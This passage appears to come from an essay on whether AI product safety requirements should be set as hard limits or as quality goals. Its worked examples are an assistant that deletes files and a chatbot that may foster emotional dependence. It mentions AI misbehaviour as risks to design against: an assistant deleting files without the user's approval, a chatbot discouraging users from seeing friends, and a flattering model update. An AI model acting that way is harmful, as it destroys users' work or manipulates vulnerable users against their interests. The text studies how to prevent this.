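| Does the control hurt a figure that the product team answers for? | If so, a quality case will probably lose as the deadline approaches | Evidence from interviews and individual cases, including the flattering ChatGPT update |
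| Can the team test the requirement? | A limit needs a test and a pass mark | Evidence from Google's build checks, though Google reserved them for faults that a tool can detect reliably |
| How severe is the harm, and can anyone undo it? | Permanent harm calls for a limit | Inference; Google's engineers agree, but nobody has compared the results |
| Who suffers the harm? | A limit matters more if the people at risk are not the ones who benefit | Mostly inference; safety training is less effective when it protects outsiders |
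| Who may waive the requirement? | Someone outside the product team should decide, on the record | Inference, consistent with research on what managers enforce |

The confirmation step conflicts with a product measure because it adds a click to every deletion. The team can easily test the step by having the assistant tidy simulated folders and counting the files it deletes without approval. Most of the harm from unwanted deletions falls on the user who gave the instruction, but on a shared drive it also falls on colleagues who never saw the confirmation request.

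The severity of the harm depends on the design. If deleted files stay in a recycle bin for 30 days, most mistakes take a few minutes to fix, and a quality goal may be enough for ordinary deletions. If the assistant can erase files permanently, the team needs a limit. Asking about severity early can therefore change the product as well as the wording of the requirement.

Safety teams can argue for some related controls on quality grounds alone. A button that restores recently deleted files is useful to customers and slows nobody down. If the product team postpones it for a month, users are no worse off, as long as the assistant still asks before deleting anything permanently. A safety team that insisted on blocking the launch over this button would use up goodwill it needs for the confirmation step.

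For permanent deletion, the safety team can combine the two framings, with a limit for the minimum and a quality goal above it:

> The assistant must not permanently delete a file unless the user has approved that deletion. People trust it with work they cannot replace, and we promise them control over their files. A release that fails the deletion test may not go out. The head of safety may grant a waiver for up to 30 days and must record the reason. Beyond this minimum, the product team chooses the design and aims for fewer, clearer questions and fewer deletions that users regret.

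Some parts of this text have better support than others. Randomised experiments with developers support stating the requirement rather than leaving it unsaid. The experiment on German website owners supports the "must", although their obligation came from the law. Self-determination theory supports giving a reason along with the rule. Leaving the design to the product team is an extrapolation from studies of requests that people were free to refuse. The 30-day waiver is a guess, and a company might need a different period.

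The government software team in Weir's trials ended up with a similar combination. It treated every security feature as compulsory, before and after the workshops, but learned to negotiate with clients about which to deliver first. The web developer's gold, silver and bronze packages could work the same way if the bronze package met the minimum. If it left out an essential protection, the client would save money while visitors to its website bore the risk.

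### A requirement that is hard to measure

A requirement that a chatbot not encourage emotional dependence conflicts with product metrics more than the file deletion requirement does, because a dependent user comes back more often and may rate the chatbot highly.

Testing for dependence is also harder, because it develops over weeks and frequent use doesn't prove it. The safety team can start with behaviour that is recognisable in a single conversation. For example, it can require that the chatbot must not discourage users from seeing friends or say that it will be hurt if they leave. If the limit were one such reply per 100 conversations, the team would need about 300 test conversations without a failure to be 95% confident that the chatbot meets it.

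People also have to agree on what counts as a failure. In Weir's work, the two people who coded the interviews began with an agreement score of 0.18, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. After they discussed their differences and made their definitions more precise, they reached 0.46, and for the two practices in the later paper they reached 0.80. A safety team could have two people rate the same conversations and then revise the definitions in the same way. A third person should then rate a fresh set, because people who discuss their ratings can come to share a mistake.

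The harm may be slight for most users but grave for a few, and a lost friendship can't be restored like a deleted file. The user suffers most, but family and friends may notice first, and satisfaction ratings don't include them. This suggests setting a limit, but one that covers only a few recognisable phrases would address only part of the problem, because a chatbot could avoid them all and still make itself the person's main company.

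The team can therefore set a narrow limit on the recognisable behaviours and a broader quality goal for the outcome. It could track the goal by asking a sample of willing users each month about their contact with other people and whether they find it hard to stop using the chatbot. At first the goal would have no pass mark, because nobody knows what a normal figure is. If the answers got worse while the chatbot kept passing its tests, that would be a sign that the limit covers the wrong behaviours.

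Who may waive the requirement matters more here, because a product manager can always say that the evidence is unclear. A named reviewer outside the product team should be able to delay a release with a written concern, even if no test has failed. To discourage vague objections, the company could ask the reviewer to describe the conversations behind the concern and say what result would settle it. All of this is inference, because the evidence shows that companies struggle with such requirements but not that this arrangement solves the problem.

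### When the business interest changes

The main objection to a quality framing is that how well it persuades depends on the company's interests, which can change while the danger to users stays the same. Suppose an assistant deletes two million files a month, and one deletion in 10,000 is a mistake that loses the user ten hours of work. Users then lose 2,000 hours a month. A three-second confirmation step would take them about 1,670 hours, so it saves time overall if it prevents every mistake. If a better model then halves the number of mistakes, the step saves 1,000 hours and still takes 1,670. By this argument the team should remove it, although 100 people a month would then lose ten hours of work each. The product manager would reach the same conclusion without a better model if the company began to judge the team by speed.

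In a mild example from Weir's trials, the small mapping firm knew which security improvements its product needed but waited to make them until new clients required them. Existing customers used the product without the improvements in the meantime, and the firm might still not have made them if those clients hadn't appeared. Interests can also change in favor of security. A year after the workshops, the 50-person software company reported that it could not sell its product without good answers to clients' questions about security.

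A moral argument tied to the company's mission has a similar weakness, because a new chief executive can rewrite the mission. Limits are not permanent either, as the teams that dropped their code audits showed. But somebody has to openly remove a limit that has a named owner, whereas a quality goal can slip down the backlog unnoticed. A limit may also outlive its purpose. For example, the company should reconsider the confirmation step if the assistant gained a reliable way to restore every deleted file. A yearly review by the limit's owner would allow for such changes without reopening the argument before every launch.
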